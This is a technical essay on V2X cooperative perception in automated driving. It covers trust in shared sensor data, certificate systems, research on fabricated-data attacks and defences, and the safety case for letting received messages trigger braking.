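The most direct protection against bad shared data is to stop using them. *Towards Collaborative Joint Perception and Prediction* (2026) describes a trigger that turns cooperation on only when it is likely to help, based on how much of the road ahead is hidden, how confident the car is in its own detections and how good the radio link is. The paper calls designing such a trigger an open research challenge.

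As in the LAST-V2X simulations, old data are easier to handle than wrong data. The car could, for example, ignore anything more than 280 milliseconds old, but it can't use a time stamp to detect a pose error, a false detection or deliberately false data.

The fallback must also work well on its own. A network always given roadside data in training may do badly without it. In Guo and colleagues' test, even a perfect fallback would only have returned the car to 7 collisions in 19 routes. If a car approaches a blind corner faster because a roadside unit reported the corner clear, and the link then fails, switching to the car's own sensors may come too late.

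The CoSel system, which Li, Que and colleagues developed, avoids most of the switching. Five times a second it does the following:

1. The planner uses only the car's own sensors to propose a set of paths and speeds, and selects one.
2. A separate network combines detections from all sources and predicts where each road user might go over the next four seconds.
3. The software estimates the chance that the planner's choice is safe.
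4. If this chance is at least 70%, the car follows the planner's choice. Otherwise it takes the most similar option that passes the test, usually the same path at a lower speed.

The estimate multiplies one factor for each road user:

1 − (chance that it exists) × (chance that the paths collide)

Suppose a roadside unit reports a car behind a building. The network estimates a 90% chance that the car is real and a 50% chance that it will cross the planned path. The factor is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, so the ego vehicle slows down. If the roadside unit sends nothing, no factor is added, and the same rule applies to the ego vehicle's own detections.

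In the 85-route test, the planner alone scored 57.6. Checking its choices against the car's own detections raised the score to 62.9, and adding roadside detections raised it to 70.7. The 95% interval for the second gain, 7.8 points, was 0.3 to 15.5 points. About 40% of the total improvement therefore did not require V2X.

The researchers also staged 72 short scenarios, most of them with a pedestrian close to the car's path, and then made every pedestrian invisible to the car's own sensors. CoSel's collisions rose only from 17 to 19, while CoDriving's rose from 19 to 32. The planner alone had 50 collisions. These results show that the design can use shared data when nothing else is available, but not that it can reject bad data. Li and colleagues assumed perfect communication and have yet to test delay or pose error.

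### Whether a car can be sure to do no worse

None of these systems has been proven to make the car drive at least as safely as it would alone. CoSel perhaps comes closest, because shared data can affect the car's choice among the planner's proposals but cannot alter the proposals. But its prediction network processes data from all sources together, so a roadside unit could still change the network's estimate of a pedestrian that the car has detected by itself. Landle and colleagues state that their system "does not guarantee collision freedom".

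A stricter rule would let shared data add objects but never remove or move those the car has detected. Shared data could still add objects that don't exist, and braking for these can also cause a crash. In 19 of CoSel's 31 collisions with other road users, the car was stationary or something hit it from behind. These collisions show that stopping is not always safe, though some of them might have happened anyway.

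No rule could guarantee a better result on every trip. A car that slows for a real hazard reaches the next junction a few seconds later and may meet a vehicle there that it otherwise would not have met. A realistic guarantee would have to cover either a particular type of error or the average over many trips.

Simulation could at least test whether cooperation raises the average collision rate. Suppose the rate is about 30% both with and without cooperation. Researchers would need roughly 1,000 runs of each kind for an 80% chance of showing, at the 5% significance level, that cooperation is no more than five percentage points worse. That is far more than 19 but easy compared with the billions of miles that a road trial would take. The routes would also have to resemble ordinary driving. *Roadside-Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2026), for instance, deliberately includes extra hidden junctions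 and unpredictable pedestrians. These work well for measuring the benefit of sharing, but they make the tests poorly suited to finding harm on a clear road.

Few studies in this area have used real cars. *CooperDrive* (2026) reports that, in tests, real vehicles shared finished detections and anticipated hazards earlier, with no change to their planning software. The paper describes the practical benefits of cooperative perception for driving decisions as "largely unverified", because most earlier work was done only in simulation.

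## False data from authorised senders

Guo and colleagues added delays and pose errors to their simulations, which imitated accidental faults. A sender that falsifies data is harder to deal with, because it can make the data look recent, precise and plausible. The first protection is the digital signature on each message.

### What a signature proves

Slides presented at NDSS (2024), a security conference, show the parts of a signed status message. The vehicle adds its signature and a certificate to the message, and the certificate contains the vehicle's public key and the signature of a certificate authority. The receiver then makes two checks:

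1. It uses the authority's public key to check the certificate. If this succeeds, an authority that the receiver trusts has authorised the device.
2. It uses the vehicle's public key to check the message. If this succeeds, the holder of the matching private key signed exactly these contents, and nobody has altered them since.

Without these checks, vehicles would accept V2X messages from almost anyone. Misell (2026) points out in *All Cars Are Broadcasting*, a talk on the European certificate system, that cheap hobby hardware can send the messages because they travel as simple Wi-Fi packets. A message from such a device fails the first check unless the device's owner has a valid certificate.

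Neither check tests whether the message's contents are true. Rutgers CAIT, a transport research centre, lists the aims of a certificate system as confidentiality, authentication, integrity and non-repudiation (the sender cannot later deny having sent the message). A message can meet all four aims and still report a false position.

False data already occur on real roads, though probably by accident. In *V2X Wardriving* (Schuster and Puch, 2026), two researchers at the German security institute Fraunhofer AISEC recorded V2X traffic while driving around and picked up a Volkswagen ID.4 that appeared to be travelling down a motorway at over 580 km/h, against the flow of traffic. A receiver can reject this because no ID.4 can go that fast, but it could not reject a report of 58 km/h from a car that was really doing 48.

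In Europe, several organisations run their own root authorities, and the EU publishes a list of those that receivers should trust. This lets a Volkswagen check a message from a roadworks trailer, but one careless organisation can weaken the whole system. *Security analysis & insights into C-ITS standard* (Laskov, 2026) summarises Misell's conclusions that the security architecture is acceptable, that its implementation is the problem, and that the organisations responsible for establishing trust are the weakest link. Misell's abstract offers to explain how audience members can get their own root authority onto the EU list. If that is as easy as it sounds, it is a serious weakness, since receivers would accept any certificate issued under that root.

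The standards may need work too. *Highway to Hack* (Gesteira Miñarro, Yoshizawa and colleagues, 2026) examines ETSI's documents for vulnerabilities and describes security gaps in the standards. North America has a more basic problem. According to 5GAA's *Credential Management Supporting V2X Commercial Deployments* (2025), neither the United States nor Canada has a common certificate policy for direct V2X, and the policies that a few providers wrote for themselves are incomplete.

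### Pseudonyms and revocation

A car that signed everything with one permanent certificate would be easy to track. Messages in the Modena recordings were 0.4 seconds apart on average. At that rate, an hour's drive produces 9,000 signed positions, which anyone nearby with a receiver can read.

European cars therefore use two kinds of certificate. An enrolment authority issues a long-term certificate tied to the vehicle's identity. A separate authorisation authority issues short-lived certificates, called authorisation tickets, which the car uses as pseudonyms to sign its messages. According to Schuster and Puch, the tickets are valid for seven days, and a car changes its ticket and other identifiers after it has been parked and entered sleep mode, although the details depend on the maker.

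This gives only partial privacy. Schuster and Puch could still recognise a car's model from its reported length, its width and the authority that issued its ticket. The EFF, an American digital rights group, criticised an earlier US plan to give each car 20 rotating certificates a week. It argued that the plan would neither prevent tracking nor give receivers good reason to trust a message's content.

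Pseudonyms also protect a car that sends false data. A receiver that detects the false data may not recognise the car after it changes pseudonym, so a bad reputation does not last. To identify the car, investigators have to link its authorisation ticket to its enrolment certificate, which requires records from both authorities. Pseudonyms also complicate any vote among senders, since the receiver must be sure that each certificate belongs to a different vehicle.

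Revocation, the withdrawal of a sender's authorisation, is harder for the same reason. Füreder (2025), of the traffic equipment supplier Yunex Traffic, lists revocation as an open challenge because each vehicle needs so many certificates. Under the plan that EFF criticised, a car would use 1,040 certificates a year. A simple blocklist would need an entry for each of a car's certificates, unless they contained a hidden link that the authority could publish.

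The alternative is to stop issuing new certificates to a car and wait for its old ones to expire. If certificates last seven days, the car could keep sending validly signed false data for up to a week after the decision to block it, or longer if it had already stored certificates for later weeks. The authority also needs good evidence before it acts, because the effects of a broken satellite receiver can look much like deliberate falsification.

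### Who could send false data

What an attacker can do depends mainly on what they control:

| Attacker | Access needed | Do signature checks stop it? | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with a radio | No valid certificate | Yes, though the radio can still crowd the channel | Lost messages |
| Owner of an equipped car | The car's own software or sensors | No | False warnings or needless braking nearby |
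| Intruder in another person's car | A flaw in the car, its app or a cloud service | No | The same, possibly in many places at once |
| Intruder in a roadside unit | The unit or the server behind it | No | False hazards or signal data for every equipped car that passes |
| Dishonest or careless authority | The power to issue certificates | No | False senders wherever receivers trust that authority |

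Connected cars rely on a lot of software that intruders could search for flaws. *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports on a University of Gothenburg study of 413 automotive software flaws disclosed between 2022 and September 2024. The flaws increasingly concerned services around the car, though Nordqvist stresses that they "are not a count of hacked cars". Georgia Tech's *Study Uncovers Security Weaknesses in Next-Generation Vehicle Technology* (2026) describes seven new flaws in standards for the networks that connect a car's internal computers. These flaws could let attackers take control of driver-assistance functions.

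Someone with that much control over a car could hurt its occupants without V2X. V2X also gives them a way to use that car to affect others whose own software is sound.

### The first attacks on shared sensing

Much of the later research builds on Zhang, Jin and colleagues' *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (2024). They assumed that the attacker controls one authorised vehicle and that some honest vehicles are nearby. The attacker tries to make the ego vehicle either detect an object that doesn't exist or miss one that does.

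Over 86% of attempts against early and intermediate fusion succeeded in 300 simulated scenarios for each kind of attack. This figure measures false detections, not crashes. Inserting a fake object counted as a success if any detected box overlapped the chosen location at all.

To study how false data affects driving, Zhang and colleagues recorded data from real cars at Mcity, a test track in Michigan, and used it to emulate two scenes with Baidu's Apollo driving software. In the first, the software stopped during a right turn for a vehicle that did not exist. In the second, it failed to detect a real vehicle while merging and reported a collision. The recordings make these cases more realistic than pure simulation, but the attacks did not cause a physical crash on the track.

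The type of fusion affects which attack is easier. With late fusion, where vehicles share finished detections, a dishonest sender could add a false object almost every time. Hiding a real object was hard as long as one honest vehicle reported it, because the attacker cannot delete an entry from another sender's list. When a network merges features instead, one sender's data can also suppress what the others detected. For a carmaker worried mainly about missed pedestrians, this is another reason to use late fusion.

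### Comparing maps of free space

Some checks need only the ego vehicle's own data. Software can reject impossible speeds, or look for a reported car in a lane that the car's camera shows to be empty. Zhang and colleagues' defence also uses other vehicles' views, and it works as follows:

1. Each vehicle uses its own lidar to divide the ground around it into free, occupied and unknown areas.
2. The vehicles exchange these maps.
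3. The ego vehicle looks for places that one map marks as free and another as occupied.
4. It merges the maps and compares them with its final list of detections. A box in a free area suggests an invented object. A moving, occupied area without a box suggests a hidden one.

The defence detected 91.5% of attacks in simulation, with a false-positive rate of 3%. That rate sounds low, but a lidar produces ten sweeps a second. If the 3% applies to each check, and errors in successive checks are independent, a car with only honest neighbours would get

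10 × 0.03 = 0.3 false alarms per second

or about one every three seconds and 1,080 an hour. The chance of at least one in any given second is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26%.

The car could wait for three alarms in a row before it responds, which would delay the response by only 0.2 seconds. If the errors were independent, this would cut false alarms to about one an hour. The reduction would probably be smaller, because most of the false alarms came from boxes badly placed around real objects, and a detector that misplaces a lorry in one sweep is likely to misplace it in the next. Distance may be more useful for identifying false alarms, since over 80% of them were more than 60 metres from any honest vehicle.

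Real attacks would also be rare. If one check in a million involved false data, the defence would raise about 33,000 false alarms for each attack it detected. An alarm may therefore be enough reason to ignore a sender briefly, but it is nowhere near enough to revoke the sender's certificates.

The defence was weaker for smaller road users. It detected about 78% of invented pedestrians and 38% of missing ones, with a false-positive rate of around 14%. These figures include ordinary detection mistakes as well as attacks. At ten checks a second, that rate gives about 1.4 false alarms every second.

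Exchanging maps also uses radio capacity. Each map is about 10 kilobytes, and Zhang and colleagues estimated that the whole procedure takes 92 milliseconds, including 10 milliseconds for transmission. At the 0.71 Mbit/s per link measured for CooperScene, sending one map would take 113 milliseconds, longer than the time between lidar sweeps.

### Consensus with the car's own view

Another defence avoids the extra maps by using the ego vehicle's own sensors as the reference. *CP-Guard* (Hu, Tao and colleagues) applies this to networks that label each patch of ground as road, vehicle, pedestrian and so on. The ego vehicle first makes a map from its own data. It then splits the other senders into two groups, merges its data with each group's in turn and measures how well each result agrees with its own map. If a group's result agrees well enough, the ego vehicle accepts all of that group's members.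 If not, it splits the group again and repeats the test until it has isolated the suspect or found enough senders it trusts.

Splitting the senders into groups takes less computation than testing them one by one. If one of 16 senders is dishonest, the car needs 8 tests to find it, rather than up to 16.

Hu and colleagues tested CP-Guard against three standard attacks. The score is the average overlap between the predicted and true areas for each class, as a percentage:

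| Situation | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Honest senders | 40.5 |
| Lower bound, apparently the car alone | 37.1 |
| False data, no defence | 14.3 to 29.8 |
| False data, CP-Guard | 38.0 to 39.3 |

CP-Guard recovered most of the performance lost to the attacks. But if the lower bound is the car alone, honest cooperation added only 3.4 points, while undefended false data lowered the score by 7 to 23, so an attacker would not have to succeed very often to cancel the benefit. For pedestrians, cooperation with CP-Guard scored 20.5 to 20.8, slightly below the lower bound of 21.2, though a gap this small may be noise.

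CP-Guard also needs a threshold for how much disagreement to accept. A fixed threshold doesn't suit every scene, because the ego vehicle sees less at a crowded junction than on an open road, so honest senders disagree with it more often there. The same group's *CP-uniGuard* (2025) extends the method to object detection and continuously adjusts the threshold, based on recent measurements, to limit false positives. It does not train a neural network to recognise attacks. *CP-uniGuard* argues that such a network would need examples of false data, which are hard to collect, and might miss attacks unlike those examples.

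A high detection rate against known attacks does not reliably show that a system is secure. Subtle or adaptive falsification can evade most current detectors, according to *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception* (Tao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) and *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026).

Researchers are working on harder cases. *GLST* (2026) proposes a defence against several attackers who each inject false features, and *All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) does not assume that any particular vehicle is honest, including the ego vehicle.

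### When only one sender can see the hidden area

All these checks need something to compare the report with. Suppose a lorry reports a pedestrian behind a parked van, and neither the ego vehicle nor anyone else with V2X can see behind the van. The ego vehicle can check that the pedestrian's reported speed is plausible and that the pedestrian is within the field of view the lorry reports for its sensors, but a carefully falsified report would pass both checks.

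Checking a report against the car's own view is little help here, because an accurate report of a hidden pedestrian also disagrees with that view. One pedestrian covers only a tiny part of the map, so the disagreement is small, and CP-Guard would probably accept both the accurate report and a report of an invented pedestrian of the same size. A stricter threshold would reject both, and the car would lose the information it most needed from V2X.

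Another vehicle that could check whether the reported lorry is there would help. If three other vehicles can see behind the van, the chance that at least one is equipped to confirm or contradict the report is 66% when 30% of vehicles are equipped, 27% when 10% are and 3% when 1% are. Conditions in Zhang and colleagues' simulations were much more favourable, as each scene had three to five connected vehicles and the honest ones could together observe 95.6% of the area within 30 metres of the ego vehicle. The defence would therefore do considerably worse on today's roads than its 91.5% result suggests.

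Requiring confirmation from a second sender can delay or prevent a car's response to a real hazard. In 5GAA's model of a cyclist who runs a red light, the car has at most 0.66 seconds to receive a message. Waiting for confirmation would use up some of that time even if a second sender were present, and if no confirmation came, the car would ignore a real cyclist. Without a confirmation requirement, the harm a single false sender can do depends on how strongly the car responds to an unconfirmed report.

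### Hardening connected vehicles

USDOT's *Integrate Reconstruction Networks and Adaptive Artificial Intelligence Models* (2026) summarises some practical lessons that American researchers have drawn from field experiments. One is to protect the whole system as well as its parts, so that a flaw in a cloud service or roadside unit can't spread to connected cars. Another is to let vehicles, remote operators and infrastructure compare their information about the same situation, which can reveal false sensor data without adding much delay.

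The researchers also recommend roadside sensors as an independent check on how vehicles behave. A camera above the junction could confirm whether a pedestrian is behind the van, even if no other car has V2X. However, the sensor must be separate from the equipment it checks, because otherwise an intruder in a roadside unit could control both a report and its confirmation.

USDOT advises designers to allow for lost packets and position errors. A detector that treats every honest error as an attack would keep rejecting useful data, but the more error it tolerates, the more deliberate falsification it can miss. A production car's position can be off by 2 metres, so a receiver can't treat a discrepancy of that size as evidence of falsification.

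### Attacks on real roads

There appears to be no documented case of anyone using false V2X data to injure a road user or cause a crash. The known attacks are limited to laboratory work, simulations and tests on recorded data.

This is weak evidence that the deployed systems are secure. Attackers have had little to gain, because only about 1% of cars in the European Union have V2X and most of these only warn their drivers. An attack might also go unnoticed. A driver who got a false warning would probably take it for an ordinary false alarm of the kind common in Tampa, and the sender's pseudonym might have changed before anyone investigated.

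## Whether a received message may brake the car

A false or inaccurate message can do the most harm if the car brakes hard in response. Researchers at Bosch, which supplies brakes and sensors to carmakers, therefore argue that today's V2X messages must not trigger automatic emergency braking (AEB). They have designed a system that responds to these messages with gentler braking instead.

### Malfunctions and functions that are not good enough

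Two standards cover the risks. ISO 26262 deals with functional safety, which 5GAA's *Safety Treatment in Connected and Automated Driving Functions phase 2* (2025) defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 deals with the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns the risk from a system that works as designed but isn't good enough. ISO 26262 applies if a computer fault makes a lorry report emergency braking when it has only broken down. If a roadside camera's neural network mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian, ISO 21448 applies because nothing has malfunctioned.

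Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by its severity (S1 to S3), how often the situation occurs (E1 to E4) and how hard it is for the people involved to avoid harm (C1 to C3). The standard's table is equivalent to adding the three numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest level, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management (QM).

5GAA's *Safety Treatment in V2X Applications* (2021) rates the risk of a false emergency-brake warning on a motorway. A faulty car reports emergency braking that isn't happening, the driver who receives the warning brakes hard, and the car behind, which has no V2X, hits the braking car. Busy motorways are common (E4), and the injuries would be severe but probably survivable (S2). 5GAA assumes that if the driver does the braking, more than 90% of drivers could avoid the harm (C2), for instance by noticing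 that there is no emergency ahead. The three scores add up to 8, which is ASIL B. If the car brakes by itself, controllability worsens to C3 and the rating rises to ASIL C. 5GAA rates a missing warning between QM and ASIL B.

Other companies rate the same functions differently. *Functional Safety for V2X use cases* (2021), from the V2X chip maker Autotalks, rates systems that only alert the driver at QM. Bosch rates AEB at ASIL B, not C. If 5GAA is right about warnings, limiting messages to warnings would not remove the need for assured data. The Tampa drivers braked no harder with a forward collision warning than without one, which slightly supports Autotalks' lower rating.

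### The argument against full braking

Zimmermann, Llatser and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases*, give Bosch's argument, which runs as follows:

1. Needless full braking is dangerous.
2. The information that triggers it must therefore meet an ASIL.
3. Standard V2X messages do not meet any ASIL.
4. So a V2X message may not trigger full braking.

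To check the first premise, suppose two cars are travelling at 50 km/h, and the driver behind takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². If the front car brakes to a stop at 9 m/s², the driver behind needs a gap of about 17 metres to avoid a collision. If it brakes at 4 m/s², about 5 metres is enough. But a distracted driver who takes two seconds to react needs about 17 metres even for the gentler braking. The 4 m/s² that Bosch allows without an ASIL is therefore a judgement about acceptable risk, because braking at that rate can still lead to a collision.

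The second premise is too strong if the receiving car can check the message another way. 5GAA suggests comparing an emergency-braking message with the car's own radar or lidar, with similar messages from other cars, or with status messages that show rapid deceleration. The sender could also have a separate monitor with its own accelerometer, which would block the message if the sender wasn't braking. These checks are realistic on a busy motorway, where several cars may brake at once. At a blind crossing, the receiver may have nothing to compare the message with.

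Bosch also qualifies this premise. Braking harder than 4 m/s² needs an ASIL if the system may brake for an unlimited time, so a short burst of harder braking might not need one. Full braking for 0.3 seconds would reduce the car's speed by about 10 km/h.

The third premise is the best supported. The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium's *White Paper on Trustworthiness in Cooperative Intelligent Transport Systems (C-ITS)* (2025) compares the consortium's current specifications with the planned second release and lists safety as "n.a." for the current one. Manufacturers declare their own compliance, and no scheme assesses the quality of their data. *Establishing safety and trust in the V2X ecosystem*, an article by the consultancy msg, adds that a receiving car cannot tell whether the sender produced its data to any Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL).

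The weakness is in the content of the messages, not their transmission. 5GAA concluded that the counters, time stamps, sender identifiers and signatures in European messages are enough to detect the communication faults that ISO 26262 covers, including loss, delay and corruption. The radio link therefore needs no safety certificate, provided that the devices at both ends can detect its errors. But a receiver can't determine how likely a correctly transmitted position is to be wrong.

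Bosch's conclusion is therefore sound for today's messages when the car has no independent confirmation. It would no longer hold if senders could show that their data met the required level.

### Giving messages an assurance level

In 2021, 5GAA proposed two ways to indicate that the data in a message meet an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). Authorities could issue special certificates only to senders whose data meet an ASIL, or senders could label each safety-relevant value in a message with the ASIL it meets.

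5GAA's *Safety Treatment in V2X Applications Phase 2* (2025) develops these ideas by sorting the evidence according to how quickly it changes:

- **Fixed evidence** includes the ASIL to which the maker developed a sensor. The authority that approves a new vehicle model could check this once and issue a certificate.
- **Slow-changing evidence** includes whether the sensors are operating in the conditions they were designed for. A car could announce when it enters or leaves those conditions.
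- **Fast-changing evidence** includes the accuracy of the current position and the health of the components that produced it. This would have to accompany the data.

A single label for the whole car would not be enough, because an ASIL applies to a particular function. 5GAA gives the example of a sensor for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front. The sensor must measure speed along the road well, but it may have blind spots that make its data useless for keeping another car in its lane. The sender usually doesn't know which function the receiver will use its data for.

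The evidence could also be far larger than the data it describes, and it might reveal the sender's identity or its maker's trade secrets. Certificates from vehicle approval would avoid much of this, but they need rules that carmakers, road operators and authorities all accept.

Progress on functional safety has been slow. ITS International's *Car2Car establish group to support cooperative automated driving* (2018) reported that the CAR 2 CAR consortium had set up a functional-safety group in February 2018. Almost eight years later, the consortium's white paper still listed functional safety and SOTIF as plans for the second release. *S2V2X* proposed a framework that treats V2X as another sensor and assigns it safety requirements. ETSI also has a group working on functional safety, according to 5GAA.

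Even a successful scheme might not settle whether a car may brake on shared detections. An ASIL certificate could show that a roadside computer was well protected against faults, but not how often its neural network falsely detects a pedestrian in low sun. A receiver would also need evidence of the network's performance in similar conditions, which falls under ISO 21448 and newer AI standards such as ISO/PAS 8800.

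### Bosch's two-stage brake

Zimmermann and colleagues' design works within the current limits. In the first stage, the car brakes at 4 m/s² in response to V2X data, on-board sensors or both. In the second, it brakes at 9 m/s², but only if its own sensors have detected the other vehicle. The software for the second stage has no access to V2X data. The driver can override the system by pressing the accelerator or steering away.

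To limit needless braking, each stage waits until the last moment at which it could still stop the car in time. Ignoring the time the brakes take to build up force, the distance needed is

stopping distance = speed × brake delay + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) with a brake delay of 0.12 seconds, this gives:

- at 4 m/s²: 1.7 + 24.1 = 25.8 metres, so braking must start 1.9 seconds before the conflict point
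- at 9 m/s²: 1.7 + 10.7 = 12.4 metres, so braking must start 0.9 seconds before it

Zimmermann and colleagues also include the build-up of braking force, which raises the distances to 26.4 and 13.8 metres and the second time to 1.0 seconds.

Gentle braking therefore needs almost a second more notice, which V2X can provide. Two cars each 39 metres from a right-angled crossing are about 55 metres apart, just within the 56-metre radio range that Bosch assumes. At 50 km/h they are 2.8 seconds from the crossing, so even after 0.3 seconds to receive and process a message, they have time to stop at 4 m/s².

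A further rule prevents the first stage from braking too long before the predicted crash. Bosch tested limits of 2, 1.5 and 1.25 seconds. With a 2-second limit, partial braking alone can stop a car from about 53 km/h. That speed falls to 38 km/h with a 1.5-second limit and to 31 km/h with a 1.25-second limit.

The first stage can still help when it cannot stop the car by itself. Suppose the limit is 1.5 seconds, the car is travelling at 50 km/h, and its own sensors can detect the crossing car only from 10 metres before the conflict point. With AEB alone, the car reaches the conflict point at 35 km/h. With both stages, it has already slowed to 39 km/h when its sensors can detect the crossing car, and it stops 1 to 1.5 metres before the conflict point.

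### Simulated crossings and reconstructed crashes

In a study published in January 2025, Zimmermann and colleagues simulated 4,175 cases in which buildings or parked cars hid a crossing car or bicycle from the ego vehicle. The ego vehicle travelled at 20 to 60 km/h, and the crossing vehicle kept a constant speed and direction.

Zimmermann, Mönnich and colleagues used more realistic cases in *Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations* (June 2025). They took 925 crashes from a German database of reconstructed injury crashes. In each, the front of a car hit the side of another car or a bicycle. They replayed each crash with the recorded paths and road conditions, but let the braking system under test slow the ego vehicle.

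The table gives the share of crashes avoided by a car with one radar and one camera:

| Braking system | Earliest V2X braking before predicted crash | Simulated crossings | Reconstructed crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEB alone | none | 61.8% | 36.4% |
| V2X partial braking alone | 2 s | not tested | 74.4% |
| V2X partial braking alone | 1.5 s | not tested | 57.1% |
| V2X partial braking alone | 1.25 s | not tested | 41.0% |
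| Two-stage | 2 s | 100% | 88.3% |
| Two-stage | 1.5 s | 98.9% | 81.9% |
| Two-stage | 1.25 s | 92.4% | 75.5% |

Better on-board sensors made much less difference than V2X in the reconstructed crashes. AEB avoided 33.9% of them with only a camera and 38.9% with a camera and five radars. In the simulated crossings, adding one radar to the camera raised AEB's result from 39.0% to 61.8%, partly because the radar was closer to the front bumper and could detect the other vehicle sooner.

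The fall from 100% to 88.3% shows how much the first study depended on predictable drivers. In real crashes, people turn, accelerate and drive on wet roads. For each reconstructed crash that a brake failed to prevent, Zimmermann and colleagues identified the most likely reasons. The percentages below are shares of all 925 crashes, and some crashes had more than one reason:

| Why the brake failed | AEB alone | V2X partial braking alone (2 s) |
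|---|---|---|
| The road was more slippery than the system assumed | 27.7% | 0.6% |
| The system waited because the driver could still steer clear | 14.5% | rule not used |
| The system detected the other vehicle too late | 12.6% | 1.8% |
| The ego vehicle was accelerating, which disables the brake | 5.7% | 4.6% |
| One of the vehicles steered unexpectedly | 4.3% | 8.9% |
| The other vehicle accelerated | 3.3% | 3.5% |
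| The time limit prevented earlier braking | 2.2% | 4.5% |
| Unclassified | 0.6% | 3.5% |

Late detection, the problem V2X is meant to solve, accounts for only 12.6% of the crashes that occur with AEB alone. Much of the advantage of V2X braking seems to come from braking earlier and more gently. A wet road may have enough grip for braking at 4 m/s² but not at 9 m/s², and V2X braking can start while the driver is still able to steer clear.

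A further test by Zimmermann and colleagues supports this reading. When they gave the AEB data on how slippery the road was and removed the rule about steering, the AEB without V2X avoided 62.3% of the crashes. The published comparison also doesn't include a car that brakes gently and early using only its own sensors. Such a car would miss some hidden vehicles, but without testing one, we can't tell how much of the gain from 36.4% to 88.3% requires V2X.

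With both stages and a 2-second limit, the largest group of remaining crashes (4.4% of the total) occurred because the system does not brake when the ego vehicle is accelerating at more than 1 m/s², so it can't help a driver who pulls out in front of traffic. With a 1.25-second limit, another 16.4% happened because the road was too slippery for the AEB and the limit kept the first stage from starting soon enough.

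All these results assume that both vehicles have V2X or that a roadside unit reports the other one, and that the radio channel is perfect within 56 metres. If only 10% of other road users had V2X and there were no roadside units, an equipped car's gain over AEB would fall from 52 percentage points to about 5. The average gain across all cars would be half a point. The system is also designed to stop the car half a metre from the other vehicle's path, which is optimistic because production cars can misreport their position by 2 metres.

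The reconstructed crashes represent about 9,600 injury crashes a year in Germany, so automatic braking that prevented all of them would reduce the country's injury crashes by only 3%.

### Speed control in production cars

Volkswagen's optional Travel Assist can already use received data to slow a car for the end of a traffic jam that is not yet visible, according to *45.000 fewer crashes. It starts with a signal* (2025) by CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company. Car2X data can also help control acceleration during assisted lane changes on motorways. CARIAD does not give the maximum deceleration. It describes V2X as a "virtual sensor" that supplements the on-board ones.

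V2X is well suited to slowing a car for a queue because the hazard stays in place and gentle braking is enough. If a car travelling at 120 km/h receives a message about a queue 500 metres ahead and slows at 1 m/s² over the next 300 metres, it will be travelling at about 81 km/h with 200 metres left and will have lost more than half its kinetic energy. If the message is wrong and there is no queue, the driver loses a few seconds.

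CleanTechnica's *Volkswagen Claims More Than 2 Million Car2X-Equipped Cars In Europe* also describes the function, drawing on the company's announcement. Neither account reports how often Travel Assist slows for queues that do not exist or how many crashes it has prevented.

In Bosch's June study, partial braking alone prevented at most 74.4% of crashes between the front of one vehicle and the side of another. The study included no rear-end crashes, but CARIAD mistakenly cites it for the claim that V2X partial braking could prevent 80% of them.

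### Braking for a crash that would not happen

Neither Bosch study measures false braking. The January paper leaves it for future work. The June test could not have measured it, because every case in the database ended in a crash, so braking was always justified.

Even accurate messages would cause some false braking. Suppose another driver approaches a stop line at 30 km/h and intends to stop. When that driver's car is 1.9 seconds from the point where the two cars' paths cross, it is 16 metres away and can stop in time at only 2.2 m/s², so the driver may not have started to brake. A system that assumes constant speed will predict a crash. At 1 second, stopping in time would take 4.2 m/s², so a driver who still hasn't braked is much more likely to be a real danger. The earlier the system brakes, the more often it will brake for drivers who were going to stop.

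Reducing the time limit from 2 to 1.5 seconds lowered the share of reconstructed crashes avoided by about six percentage points, but it should also prevent some false braking. Choosing the best limit requires considering both effects.

For a rough estimate of how reliable the system must be, suppose an equipped car meets 20 crossing vehicles a day and brakes needlessly for one in every 10,000. Its driver would have one false alarm every 16 months, which drivers might accept. Germany has about 49 million cars, so the 9,600 crashes a year that Bosch's cases represent amount to one a year for every 5,000 cars. There would be about 3,700 needless brakings for each of these crashes. If more than about one in 7,000 needless brakings caused an injury crash, they would cancel the 52-point gain over AEB. Partial braking may well cause fewer injury crashes than that, but road data are needed to confirm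 it.

### Relying on alerts that may not come

A system can also cause harm by failing to warn or brake. Drivers who get used to V2X warnings or braking at blind crossings may approach faster or look less carefully, even though most other cars still have no radio to send the messages the system relies on.

Suppose the system prevents every crash with equipped vehicles, which make up 10% of those the driver meets. If the driver becomes careless and the risk from the other 90% rises by 11%, that rise cancels the benefit. With 1% equipped, a 1% rise would be enough. Overreliance is therefore most dangerous when few vehicles are equipped, though these figures don't predict how drivers will behave.

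A display that shows a crossing as clear because no messages have arrived would make this worse. 5GAA stresses that missing data don't mean the road is empty. A safer design would warn of known hazards but never show the road as clear just because it had received no messages. Automatic speed control should follow the same rule. It could slow the car in response to a message but should not speed it up because none came.

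### Who answers for another party's data

Suppose a lorry wrongly reports a pedestrian, the ego vehicle brakes, and a third car hits it from behind. The driver of the third car may have followed too closely. The ego vehicle's maker chose to let the message trigger braking, the lorry's maker supplied the false detection, and an authority certified the lorry as a sender.

5GAA wants responsibility to stay as close as possible to whoever performs the action, here the ego vehicle. It therefore prefers senders to transmit doubtful data with evidence of its quality, so that the receiver can decide how to use it. msg likewise assigns the task of checking data to the receiving vehicle. These engineering principles do not determine who must pay damages. According to the CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium, legal and regulatory frameworks for accountability are still under discussion.

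This principle gives carmakers a reason to be cautious. A carmaker that must answer for braking on data it cannot check will probably limit the function to warnings or gentle slowing. An assurance certificate could shift some responsibility to the sender, but 5GAA notes that senders may not want to accept liability for the evidence they provide. A lorry maker, for example, has little reason to take on that risk because it gains little from helping other companies' cars to brake.

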